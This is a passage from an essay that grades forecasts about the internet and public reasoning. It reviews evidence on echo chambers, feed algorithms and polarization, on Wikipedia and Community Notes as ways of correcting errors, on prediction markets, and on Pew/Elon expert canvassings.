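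The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro made the first thorough test. They used the isolation index, a measure from research on racial segregation. For each news outlet, they calculated what share of its visitors were conservative, leaving out people who called themselves middle of the road. A person's conservative exposure is the average of that share across the outlets they visit. The index is the average conservative exposure of conservatives minus that of liberals. It is 0 if both groups use the same outlets equally and 100 points if they have no outlet in common.

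Suppose ten conservatives and ten liberals each visit one of two sites. Six conservatives and four liberals visit site A, and the other four conservatives and six liberals visit site B.

- Six conservatives have an exposure of 60% and four have an exposure of 40%, so their average is 52%.
- Four liberals have an exposure of 60% and six have an exposure of 40%, so their average is 48%.
- The index is 52 − 48 = 4 points.

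If the sites split nine to one instead of six to four, the averages are 82% and 18% and the index is 64 points. The index therefore stays low until audiences become very lopsided. The table gives the revised figures that Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011) published a year later.

| Where Americans got news or met people | Isolation index (points) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
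| Magazines | 4.7 |
| Local newspapers | 4.8 |
| Internet news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Clubs, schools and places of worship | 14.5 |
| Workplace | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| People they discussed politics with | 39.4 |

In the two-site example, an index of 7.5 corresponds to audiences that split about 64 to 36. The average conservative's online news diet resembled that of someone who read only usatoday.com, and the average liberal's resembled that of someone who read only cnn.com. Few people relied on extreme sites. Visitors to conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh's site were more likely than the typical online news reader to have also visited the New York Times site. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found no sign that segregation had grown since 2004.

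Sunstein's "mostly or only" was therefore wrong about news sites in 2009. In *#Republic* (2017), the third version of his book, he cited this research and accepted that "most people do not consume news in a partisan way", as a review from the Richmond Fed points out. He was right about the direction, since online news was more segregated than most older media. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that the index for all news media combined was 4.9 with the internet and would have been 3.8 without it.

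The comparison with personal contact is less reliable. Most of those figures come from a survey that asked people how many of their acquaintances were *strongly* liberal or *strongly* conservative. Leaving out people with milder views probably makes offline life look more divided than it is. Even so, Sunstein had counted on workplaces and neighbourhoods to provide the chance encounters that the internet would take away, and they seem to have provided fewer than he assumed.

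The data also come from before most people got news through a feed. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues found high ideological segregation in political news, using records from 208 million American users during the 2020 election. Segregation was higher in what people saw than in what their friends and the pages they followed had posted, and higher still in what people clicked on or shared.

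Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted that online segregation would probably stay low. One reason they gave was that tailored reporting was expensive, because no computer program could turn a story with a liberal slant into a conservative account of the same facts. Language models now do this easily, so that reason no longer holds. The prediction was partly right, and was more accurate for news websites than for Facebook.

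### Did software do the narrowing?

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, who worked at Facebook, compared how much the site's ranking software and users' own choices reduced exposure to opposing political views. They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. The software made conservatives about 5% less likely to see a story from the other side, and liberals about 8% less likely. Users' clicking reduced exposure by a further 17% for conservatives and 6% for liberals. Their choice of friends had already removed more opposing stories than either the software or their clicking did. The study suggests that the software had a real but modest effect, although people who announce their politics are unusual.

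Ro'ee Levy's *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021) found that Facebook's software filtered news in the way Pariser had complained about. Levy invited a random selection of 37,494 American Facebook users to follow liberal or conservative news outlets. Facebook then showed people fewer posts from outlets they disagreed with than from outlets they agreed with, even though they had followed both.

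The evidence for filter bubbles is thinner outside Facebook. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report that earlier studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little sign of them. But *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which rankings that were personalized and also rewarded engagement divided audiences further and led people to more extreme content. Pariser may have identified a real risk of such designs but exaggerated how far it had come true in the services of 2011.

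### Did people come to share less?

Sunstein's forecast that shared experience would decline has better support. By Pew Research Center's count, the audience for the three big American networks' evening newscasts fell from about 52 million in 1980 to about 22 million in 2009, a clear loss of shared news. Online news audiences did not spread out as widely as he feared, since Gentzkow and Shapiro found that four large sites received more than half of all visits.

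Cable television started that loss before the web existed. Markus Prior showed that many of the people who left the news switched to entertainment rather than to partisan media. In *Shaking Hands* (2001), the press historian Michael Schudson had made the broader objection that common experience also comes from everyday life, where it might even be growing. Nobody has a good measure of this everyday common experience.

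### Do like-minded groups become more extreme?

Like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk face to face. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet: Foe of Democracy?* (2009) describes an experiment in which Sunstein and colleagues had groups of liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and groups of conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change, same-sex civil unions and affirmative action. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and members of each group agreed with one another more than before.

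A British experiment by Sara Hobolt and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in online conversation. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, the researchers recruited people from a representative sample to discuss immigration policy over Zoom with very little guidance. In like-minded groups, views became more extreme and dislike of the other side grew, while in mixed groups that dislike fell.

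Reading opposing views in a feed is a weaker experience than discussing them, and the evidence on its effects conflicts. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the other side's politicians and commentators. Republicans who followed a liberal account became more conservative, while Democrats showed no significant change. In Levy's experiment, by contrast, Facebook users came to dislike the opposing party slightly less after following news outlets from its side. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, whose review includes both experiments, point out that one used opinion leaders and the other used news outlets. If that difference explains the conflicting results, more contact with opposing views, Sunstein's preferred remedy, can help or backfire depending on who presents them.

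### Did the people who were online polarize most?

Americans did come to dislike the opposing party more. Surveys measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The gap began to widen before the web existed, so the internet cannot have started the trend, though it may have sped it up.

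In *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (2017), Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro reasoned that if the internet was the main cause, polarization should have risen most among the heaviest internet users. They combined nine measures, including the thermometer gap and voting for one party in every race, into an index set to 1 in 1996. By 2012 the index had risen by 0.05 among adults under 40, about 80% of whom used social media, and by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over, fewer than 20% of whom did. A later version with data to 2016 gave a similar result. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the three economists reported that polarization had risen twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among adults under 40.

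An average of so many measures can hide differences between them. In its review of the later version, the Polarization Research Lab noted that two of the measures, straight-ticket voting and holding consistently liberal or conservative views, had risen *more* among likely internet users. According to the review, growing internet use was associated with at most 17% of the total rise.

A more basic objection is that effects may spill over from users to everyone else. In simplified form:

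change in a group's polarization = a × (growth in its own internet use) + b × (growth in everyone's use) + other causes

The term with b is the same for the old and the young, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. Suppose politicians learn from young users' angry posts to campaign more angrily, and the old then watch them on cable television. The internet would be polarizing the old even if they never went online. Boxell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but answered that spillovers would have to be quite large compared with the direct effect. That is a fair reply, though large spillovers are plausible in politics because everyone has the same parties and candidates.

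The comparison also assumes that other causes affected old and young alike, but they may not have, because older Americans watch more cable news. Boxell (2018), in *Demographic Change and Political Polarization in the United States*, estimated that demographic changes could account for 25 to 59% of the rise in polarization between 1984 and 2016. The rest could have other causes, including the internet.

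### Broadband and partisan dislike

In *The Hostile Audience*, Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2015) used a natural experiment to study broadband's effect on partisan hostility without comparing old and young people. After 1996, American states passed different laws on what cities could charge companies for laying cables under public land. Looser laws made broadband cheaper to build and had no obvious connection with how people felt about politicians. The researchers combined an index of these laws with surveys of 114,803 people who supported or leaned towards a party in 2004 and 2008. They measured hostility as the gap between people's ratings of their own party's presidential candidate and the other party's.

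Hostility was higher where the laws were looser. If every state had adopted the loosest laws, hostility would have risen from about 0.65 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lelkes and colleagues found slightly smaller effects when they used terrain instead of laws, since cables cost less to lay on flat ground. They suspected that the amount people read mattered more than the mix. Someone who reads two partisan articles for every balanced one, and then doubles their reading, also doubles the number of extra partisan articles they read, even though their taste hasn't changed. Browsing records from 2004 fit this idea, because households with broadband visited partisan sites about twice as much as households with dial-up.

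The estimate is imprecise because the laws varied among only 48 states and had a fairly weak effect on the number of broadband providers. It is also consistent with the age comparison, since broadband could raise hostility by a couple of points without being its main cause.

Comparing countries allows for spillovers within each one. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2022), Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro followed 12 wealthy democracies over four decades. Dislike between parties rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden. The internet spread widely in all 12, so it does not polarize every society that adopts it. But a comparison of 12 countries cannot rule out that it polarizes those where two parties already dominate politics.

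### Paying people to leave Facebook

The 2018 trial in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook also measured polarization. Among 1,661 users, those who left scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on an index of political polarization. The difference came mainly from policy views and from seeing less one-sided news. Their dislike of the other party did not change detectably.

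In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues (2021) found the opposite of what Sunstein would expect. People who left Facebook for a week thought less well of other ethnic groups, especially if they lived among their own ethnic group. For those people, Facebook was probably more ethnically mixed than their neighbourhood.

Allcott and colleagues ran a much larger trial before the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and the treatment groups stayed off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The effects on disagreement about issues and on dislike of the other party were both close to zero, and the samples were large enough to detect quite small effects.

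### Changing the feed

During the same election, academics working with Meta changed what people saw on Facebook for three months, in trials with about 23,000 users each. One trial replaced the ranked feed with posts in order of time. People then saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences, as Pariser would have predicted, but their views and their dislike of the other party did not change. Another trial removed reshared posts and also found no change in either. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from 54% to 36% and found no effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. That trial should have detected an effect if one-sided feeds quickly made people more extreme.

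Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison group did not see the usual feed. That could have hidden some harm done by the normal ranking. The objection matters less for Nyhan's trial, which changed the sources directly.

Researchers have run newer trials without the platforms' help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts down the feed warmed feelings towards the other party by about 2 degrees, and moving them up cooled feelings by a similar amount.

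Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings over six months on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people. Some promoted posts that both parties might value. Together, the five rankings narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees, but they had no detectable effect on knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Two reduced polarization significantly on their own. One of these added news from politically varied sources, and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage. These results suggest that hostility matters at least as much as one-sidedness, which was Sunstein and Pariser's main concern.

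Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Dislike of the other party did not change. The ranked feed promoted conservative content and moved average opinion to the right, whereas a filter bubble should push liberals and conservatives apart.

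### Why short trials cannot settle a twenty-year question

A trial compares people who change their feed with people in the same society who do not, so it can estimate a but not b in the equation above. Suppose that a person's own use of social media adds 1 degree to the thermometer gap and that everyone else's use adds 8 degrees by making candidates and news angrier. A perfect trial would measure 1 degree, although the full effect is 9. If everyone else's use instead reduced the gap by 1 degree, the full effect would be zero, but the trial would still measure 1.

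Researchers who studied X also suggested, through the University of St.Gallen, that political identities may take much longer to shift than a trial of several weeks allows. Removing a technology may not undo its effects either. In their trial, switching off the ranked feed did not reverse its effects, and users kept following the conservative activists whom the software had led them to follow. Most people in the 2020 trials had used Facebook for years before researchers changed their feeds.

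The small effect found by Stray and colleagues, 1.5 degrees, equals two and a half years of the American trend, or an eighth of the 12 degrees that twenty years would add. These figures don't show how much ranking contributed to the trend, because the trial compared new rankings with existing ones, not existing rankings with no ranking. The trial also reached only desktop computers. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because people who post would then have a reason to write differently, which is plausible but untested.

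The null results rule out a large, fast effect on individual users, which many popular accounts of echo chambers imply. A slow effect on whole societies remains possible, but that possibility is not evidence for it. In SNS's *Social Media and Political Polarization* (2020), Gentzkow found it hard to see how digital media alone could explain the trends of the previous two decades, but he expected digital media's influence to grow.

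### Did self-government suffer?

Sunstein did not say what he would count as damage to self-government, so the last part of his argument is the hardest to grade. Stray and colleagues list harms that researchers have linked to partisan hostility, including political violence, lower trust and weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence for some of these links. In one set of experiments, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (2023) changed how much people disliked the other party and found no change in their support for democratic norms. Hostility may damage self-government in other ways, such as by making compromise politically risky for politicians, which experiments on voters would miss.

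### Verdicts

A forecast made up of several steps is less likely to come true than any one of them. If each of Sunstein's four steps had an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance of all four being right would be only 24%. Partisans in the United States did grow more hostile, as he forecast, but the evidence that echo chambers caused this is much weaker.

| Forecast | Trend | Cause |
|---|---|---|
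| **Sunstein (2001)** | | |
| People reading mostly or only their own side | Failed for news sites to 2009; partly borne out on Facebook by 2020 | Contested |
| Fewer shared experiences | Partly borne out | Contested |
| Like-minded groups becoming more extreme | Borne out in discussion groups; unresolved for feeds | Contested |
| Growing polarization | Borne out in the United States; partly borne out across wealthy democracies | Contested |
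| Damage to self-government | Unresolved, because he named no measure | Unsupported |
| **Pariser (2011)** | | |
| Software narrowing what people see without their choosing it | Partly borne out | Contested |
| That narrowing driving people apart | Unresolved | Contested |

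## 2004 to 2010: forecasts that open collaboration would correct errors

Sunstein and Pariser thought of people online mainly as readers, but other forecasters thought of them as editors. These forecasters expected large numbers of loosely linked people to find and fix mistakes better than a professional staff could. The forecast is older than the web, but their favourite example was Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that anyone can edit.

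### Drexler's links and Hanson's bets

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, worried that bad ideas persist in print because most readers of the original never see the refutation. He proposed a hypertext network, in which documents are linked in both directions, so that anyone reading a claim could see the objections critics had attached to it. Drexler forecast that critics would clear away nonsense "almost as soon as it pops into sight", and he returned to the idea in a 1987 essay on hypertext publishing. He also expected "even greater heaps of utter garbage", which readers would avoid by following recommendations from people they respected.

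The Web that arrived a few years later has only one-way links, so someone who publishes a falsehood controls which pages it links to and has little reason to include a refutation. Drexler still called the Web "a major step" in a 1996 afterword, and said developers were working on the abilities it lacked.

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Robin Hanson, then a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, complained that academics gain more from telling a good story than from being right, and proposed betting markets on disputed scientific questions. If a contract pays $1 when a theory proves true and nothing otherwise, a price of 20 cents implies a 20% chance. Anyone who believes the chance is 30% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up.

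Geologists dismissed Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades. Hanson imagined him offering to bet on it at odds that implied a 20% chance it was true. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave the odds at 20%. Most of this is a proposal, which this audit does not grade. But Hanson also forecast that market odds would "predict at least as well as any other co-existing consensus mechanism", and researchers have since tested that.

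### From averaged guesses to a shared page

James Surowiecki, a business columnist at The New Yorker, gave the general idea its popular name in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). He retells how the scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a livestock fair in 1906. The mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

Averages like this work because unrelated errors cancel out. If a typical guess misses by 75 pounds, the average of 787 unrelated guesses should miss by about 75/√787, or 2.7 pounds. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because people overheard one another, the average typically misses by about 24 pounds, and adding more people barely helps. Surowiecki therefore listed four conditions for a wise crowd: diversity of opinion, independence, decentralization and a way to combine the answers. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) reduced that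 independence by letting Swiss students see one another's estimates of factual quantities, and the estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group.

Wikipedia does not fit this theory well, because its editors read one another's work and nobody averages their answers. Yochai Benkler, a law professor then at Yale, offered an explanation that fits better in *The Wealth of Networks* (Benkler, 2006). People writing on a wiki have to share one text, where their views must "jostle for space, and accommodate each other", while people in a discussion forum can each post an opinion and leave. He also pointed to the habit of linking to original documents, which lets readers check a claim for themselves.

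Benkler forecast that volunteers could take over the press's role as a watchdog. He cited the bloggers who in 2002 kept attention on Senator Trent Lott's praise for a segregationist presidential campaign until newspapers took up the story and Lott resigned as Republican leader. Benkler conceded that the story might have attracted wide attention without them.

Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University, made Wikipedia a key example in *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), as Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost, noted in 2010. He argued that people had plenty of time for such projects. In a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Shirky on Creativity in the New Media*, he estimated that Americans spent about 200 billion hours a year watching television, enough to build Wikipedia 2,000 times. But he did not think openness was enough. In a 2006 reply to a critic, quoted by the Institute for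 the Future of the Book, he described Wikipedia as a community with "a large and growing number of regulatory mechanisms".

In 2006 Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, announced Citizendium, a rival encyclopedia that would give experts more authority. In his most testable forecast, Shirky predicted that it would fail because contributors would fight over who counted as an expert, according to Boing Boing's *Clay Shirky* (2006). The plainest forecast about errors came in a blog post from the same year, *Seven Wikipedia Fallacies*, which held that complaining about a mistake was nearly enough to get it fixed, and that the process would produce an encyclopedia of "constantly improving quality".

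### Keen's opposite forecast

Andrew Keen, a former internet entrepreneur, expected "less culture, less reliable news, and a chaos of useless information". *The Great Seduction*, the first chapter of *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), contains a good deal of mockery but also a serious argument about accountability and money. Keen argues that a newspaper pays people to prevent falsehoods because it loses something when it prints one, while an anonymous contributor loses nothing and may have a hidden interest. His best example was a YouTube video ridiculing Al Gore's climate film, which looked like an amateur's joke but which the Wall Street Journal traced to a lobbying firm whose clients included ExxonMobil.

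Keen also argued that free amateur material was taking revenue from professional editors and reporters. This strengthens his forecast, because amateurs get many of their facts from professionals. If free material put reporters out of work, amateurs would have less reporting to check their claims against.

His case against Wikipedia itself was weaker. Kenneth Lay, the former head of Enron, died in 2006. Within six minutes that day, editors changed the cause of death in Lay's entry from suicide to a heart attack, back to suicide, and back to a heart attack. The 10:11 version misled anyone who read it, but the entry was correct by 10:12.

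### Wikipedia and Britannica

In December 2005 Nature published the first comparison of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica to use expert reviewers. Nature sent the reviewers pairs of science entries without saying which encyclopedia each came from, and got usable reviews of 42 pairs. Times Higher Education's *Wikipedia matches Encyclopaedia Britannica for science, peer review finds* (2005) reported that the reviewers found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Eight of the errors were serious, four in each encyclopedia.

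Britannica attacked the study three months later in *Fatally Flawed* (2006). It complained that reviewers had counted disputed judgments as errors, and that some had seen excerpts, or text from its other publications, instead of complete entries. It also objected to the claim that Wikipedia came close. Nature stood by the study and replied that four errors per entry was close to three. Britannica's objection to "close" was reasonable, since reviewers found 32% more errors in Wikipedia. But the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia each entry came from, so their mistakes should have affected both. Keen's argument implies a far wider gap between the work of unpaid strangers and that of an established publisher.

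The comparison covered only science, where few people have a motive to lie. Earlier in 2005, someone had added a false claim to Wikipedia linking John Seigenthaler, a former assistant to Robert Kennedy, to Kennedy's assassination. The claim went uncorrected for about four months because few people read the page.

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu (2018) compared the political slant of the wording in nearly 4,000 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Britannica. Wikipedia's were more slanted, mostly towards the Democrats, but the difference shrank with more revisions, as the optimists had forecast. Sina Semnani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help find statements in the English Wikipedia that contradict other statements there, and estimated that at least 3.3% of its facts do. One statement in a contradictory pair may be correct, and the method misses errors that Wikipedia repeats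 consistently, so the figure is not an overall error rate.

Volunteers became scarcer after the forecasts. The English Wikipedia had more than 51,000 active editors at its peak in 2007 and about 31,000 by 2013, though the number later recovered to nearly 40,000. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues (2013) attributed much of the decline to Wikipedia's defences against vandals. Software and experienced editors increasingly rejected newcomers' work, including honest attempts to help, and many newcomers left.

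Wikipedia's defences against vandalism do work. ClueBot NG, a program that reverses vandalism, broke down four times in early 2011, which gave Stuart Geiger and Halfaker a natural experiment. While it was down, bad edits lasted almost twice as long, but people eventually removed them. Wikipedia's record therefore supports Shirky's account of a heavily regulated community better than the idea that many readers are enough to correct errors. It also fits the argument of Kreiss, Finn and Turner (2011), who criticised a "utopian orthodoxy" about collaboration and defended the merits of bureaucracy.

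### Corrections attached to posts

Community Notes comes closer to Drexler's plan. Twitter, now X, launched it as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write notes correcting a post, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note beneath the post if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political side win, so the software tries to separate a note's quality from its appeal to one side. It counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and fits this equation to all the ratings:

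predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The software estimates these viewpoints from which people tend to rate notes alike, without data on who is on the left or right. iₙ is the note's helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain, and it generally has to reach about 0.4 for the note to appear.

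Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ignoring some adjustments in the real system:

- If everyone in one camp and nobody in the other finds a note helpful, iₙ is 0 and the note stays hidden, even if the first camp supplies 90% of the raters.
- If everyone in one camp and 60% of the other find it helpful, iₙ is 0.3, so it still stays hidden.
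- If everyone in both camps finds it helpful, iₙ is 0.5 and the note appears.

Notes that pass the test of agreement across camps seem to be accurate, although both camps can share a mistake. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Requiring this agreement does not force equal treatment of the parties. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) found that 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats had notes marking them as misleading.

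Because of this caution, most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined 1.76 million notes and found that X had published fewer than 10% of them. Many of the others probably deserved to stay hidden, but not all. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election that had accurate notes, and found that X had not shown the notes on 209 of them. Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with a similar system in 2025. In September of that year, it reported that it had published 6% of the notes written so far.

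The other weakness is that notes appear slowly. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tracked about 40,000 posts and compared those that received notes with similar posts that did not. People reposted the noted posts about 46% less once the note appeared, but only about 12% less over the posts' whole life. This implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposting had already happened when the typical note arrived. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) had earlier found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced the system widely, and they attributed this to the delay. Yang Gao, Maggie Zhang and Huaxia Rui (2025) found that users were about 32% more likely to delete their own posts after a note appeared on them.

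### Betting on which studies would hold up

Psychologists and economists gave Hanson's idea a good test when they began repeating published experiments on a large scale. Before the results came in, organisers gave researchers small sums to bet in prediction markets on which findings would replicate. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated, and the markets predicted the right result 73% of the time. Researchers evidently knew a good deal about which work was unreliable that had not appeared in the journals.

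In the same projects, averaging researchers' survey estimates predicted the results almost as well as betting did. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the results, and survey averages 0.56. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found that well-designed polls of forecasters could beat markets on geopolitical questions once statisticians combined the answers carefully.

Hanson wanted journalists to report betting odds on scientific controversies, and governments and the media to treat those odds as "our best expert consensus". For most of the time since, hardly anyone has done so. One reason is legal restrictions on betting. In *Idea Futures* (1996), Hanson knew of no country except Britain that allowed betting on anything but sport, and *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future* (2013), a law review article, still discussed whether markets in scientific claims were legal in the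 United States. Another reason is political opposition. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a market Hanson had helped design on events in the Middle East, the day after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism.

Hanson's own example also suggests that raising enough money would be a problem. In it, a laboratory spends $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle, and learns that a high mass is very unlikely. It bets against a high mass when the market price implies a 4% chance, publishes its result, and sells when the chance has fallen to 0.7%, for a profit of $400,000. But each bet would cost at least 96 cents and sell for about 99.3 cents, a gain of at most 3.3 cents. The laboratory would therefore need at least 12 million bets, costing more than $11 million, and few scientific questions attract that much money. Someone also has to settle the bets, and the replication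 markets worked because other researchers had already agreed to repeat the experiments.

Prediction markets are no longer marginal in election coverage. In December 2025, CNN and CNBC agreed to show prices from Kalshi, an American betting exchange. Most trading on Kalshi was on sport, though, and disputed science remained a tiny part of the business.

### Why Wikipedia did best

Openness alone does not explain Wikipedia's success. Its predecessor, Nupedia, was also open to anyone, but its seven-stage editing process produced only about two dozen articles in a year, according to the London Review of Books' *The Wikipedia Revolution*. Citizendium, Sanger's expert-led alternative, attracted too few contributors, O'Neil reported in *Shirky and Sanger, or the costs of crowdsourcing* (2010). Shirky was right that Citizendium would fail, though he described a somewhat different failure. Small obstacles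 put off volunteers, whereas a Wikipedia reader could fix a mistake in seconds.

Rules about sources became more important as Wikipedia grew. Editors win arguments by citing reliable publications, and personal expertise counts for little, so the site depends on the professional publishers whose decline worried Keen. Sverrir Steinsson (2023) traced how articles on fringe subjects changed from presenting pseudoscience as one view among several to calling it false. Editors gradually agreed on a stricter reading of the site's neutrality rule, and those who favoured fringe views lost disputes and left. This process differed from the one Surowiecki described, which relied on a diverse crowd.

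Requiring editors to agree on one page also helps, as Benkler expected. Feng Shi and colleagues (2019) estimated editors' politics from what else they edited, and found that articles edited by a mix of committed liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than those whose editors leaned one way. The mixed groups had longer arguments on the discussion pages but kept closer to the article's content. Shared editing can fail when one faction controls who may edit. Nationalist administrators ran the Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade and blocked people who objected to its distorted history, although it used the same software as other Wikipedias.

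On X, by contrast, a correction leaves the original post intact, and its author may still profit from the attention. The company has tried to change that incentive by refusing to share advertising revenue from posts that carry notes. People also usually visit Wikipedia to learn something, so accuracy is part of what attracts them, whereas people scrolling through a feed have not asked for a correction. Wikipedia's advantage may be shrinking. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, partly because search engines and chatbots now answer questions directly. This decline could eventually leave fewer people to correct mistakes.

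Investigative reporting lacks most of these advantages, which is probably why Benkler's watchdog forecast fared worse than his encyclopedia forecast. Correcting a sentence takes a minute, but uncovering corruption can take months and provoke a lawsuit. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy (2020) found that American local governments paid more to borrow after a local newspaper closed. They suggested that lenders saw more risk when nobody was watching officials. If so, volunteers had not taken over the newspapers' watchdog role.

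### Verdicts

Wikipedia is the optimists' strongest evidence. Within five years, unpaid strangers wrote an encyclopedia nearly as accurate as Britannica on science, which they could not plausibly have done without the internet. Their success does not extend to every kind of open collaboration, or to news as a whole. Keen was wrong about Wikipedia, but he correctly predicted that professional newsrooms would shrink. American newspapers cut more than half of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, although most of the lost revenue went to online advertising companies rather than to the amateurs he blamed.

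| Forecast | Trend | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Linked criticism quickly clearing away false claims (Drexler) | Partly borne out on X, where notes are often late; unresolved elsewhere, because the web lacks two-way links | Contested |
| Betting odds predicting at least as well as other measures of expert opinion (Hanson) | Partly borne out | Contested |
| Diverse, independent groups judging better than most of their members (Surowiecki) | Borne out | Supported |
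| Volunteers producing a good encyclopedia and correcting its errors (Benkler, Shirky) | Borne out | Supported |
| Volunteers taking over the press's watchdog role (Benkler) | Partly borne out | Contested |
| Citizendium failing (Shirky) | Borne out | Contested, because it lacked recruits |
| Anonymous editing making Wikipedia unreliable (Keen) | Failed for most subjects; partly borne out on neglected pages and in captured editions | Contested |
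| Amateur material shrinking professional newsrooms (Keen) | Borne out | Supported for the internet; unsupported for amateurs |

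## 2004 to 2020: what panels of experts predicted for fixed dates

In 2004, Pew Research Center and Elon University began asking large groups of invited experts to vote on written statements about what the internet would be like in a named year. They had run 12 of these canvassings by the end of 2020. Benkler, Shirky and Keen, by contrast, chose their own words and set no deadline for most of their forecasts. The canvassings are the best material for grading forecasts about public reasoning because they preserve the exact wording, the target date and the number of people on each side, and because a grader doesn't have to rely on whichever predictions became famous.

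The main weakness is that people chose whether to answer, so the votes represent only those who replied. For the 2004 canvassing, Pew emailed a list of experts and asked them to forward the invitation to colleagues. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports that 1,286 people replied, about half of whom had been online before 1993. Later response rates were low. For Pew Research Center's *The Future of Digital Spaces and Their Role in Democracy* (2021), the organisers invited more than 10,000 people and 862 answered.

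According to Elon University's *The Story Behind the 2004 Survey Questions*, the organisers deliberately wrote the survey's statements with several layers to start a discussion. This produced interesting comments but also compound forecasts, and none of the available responses (agree, disagree or "challenge") clearly suited someone who believed only half of one.

### What the 2004 panel expected by 2014

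Five of the 14 statements concerned public reasoning or civic life. The table gives percentages of all 1,286 respondents, and the missing 15 to 19% did not answer.

| Statement for 2014, shortened | Agreed | Disagreed | Challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people will filter out opposing political views, which will polarize debate and make consensus difficult or impossible | 32% | 37% | 13% |
| Extreme political, religious and violent groups will solidify and grow | 48% | 22% | 11% |
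| The internet will substantially increase civic involvement | 42% | 29% | 13% |
| The internet will make social networks far larger, which will increase trust | 39% | 20% | 27% |
| Security problems will be solved, most American votes will be cast online, and turnout will rise | 32% | 35% | 15% |

Every part of the statement about online voting proved false. In 2014 only some states accepted ballots over the internet, mostly from soldiers and citizens abroad. Turnout in that year's midterm elections was about 37% of eligible voters, the lowest since the Second World War. Even in Estonia, which had let everyone vote online since 2005, only about 31% of the votes in the 2014 European election were cast online.

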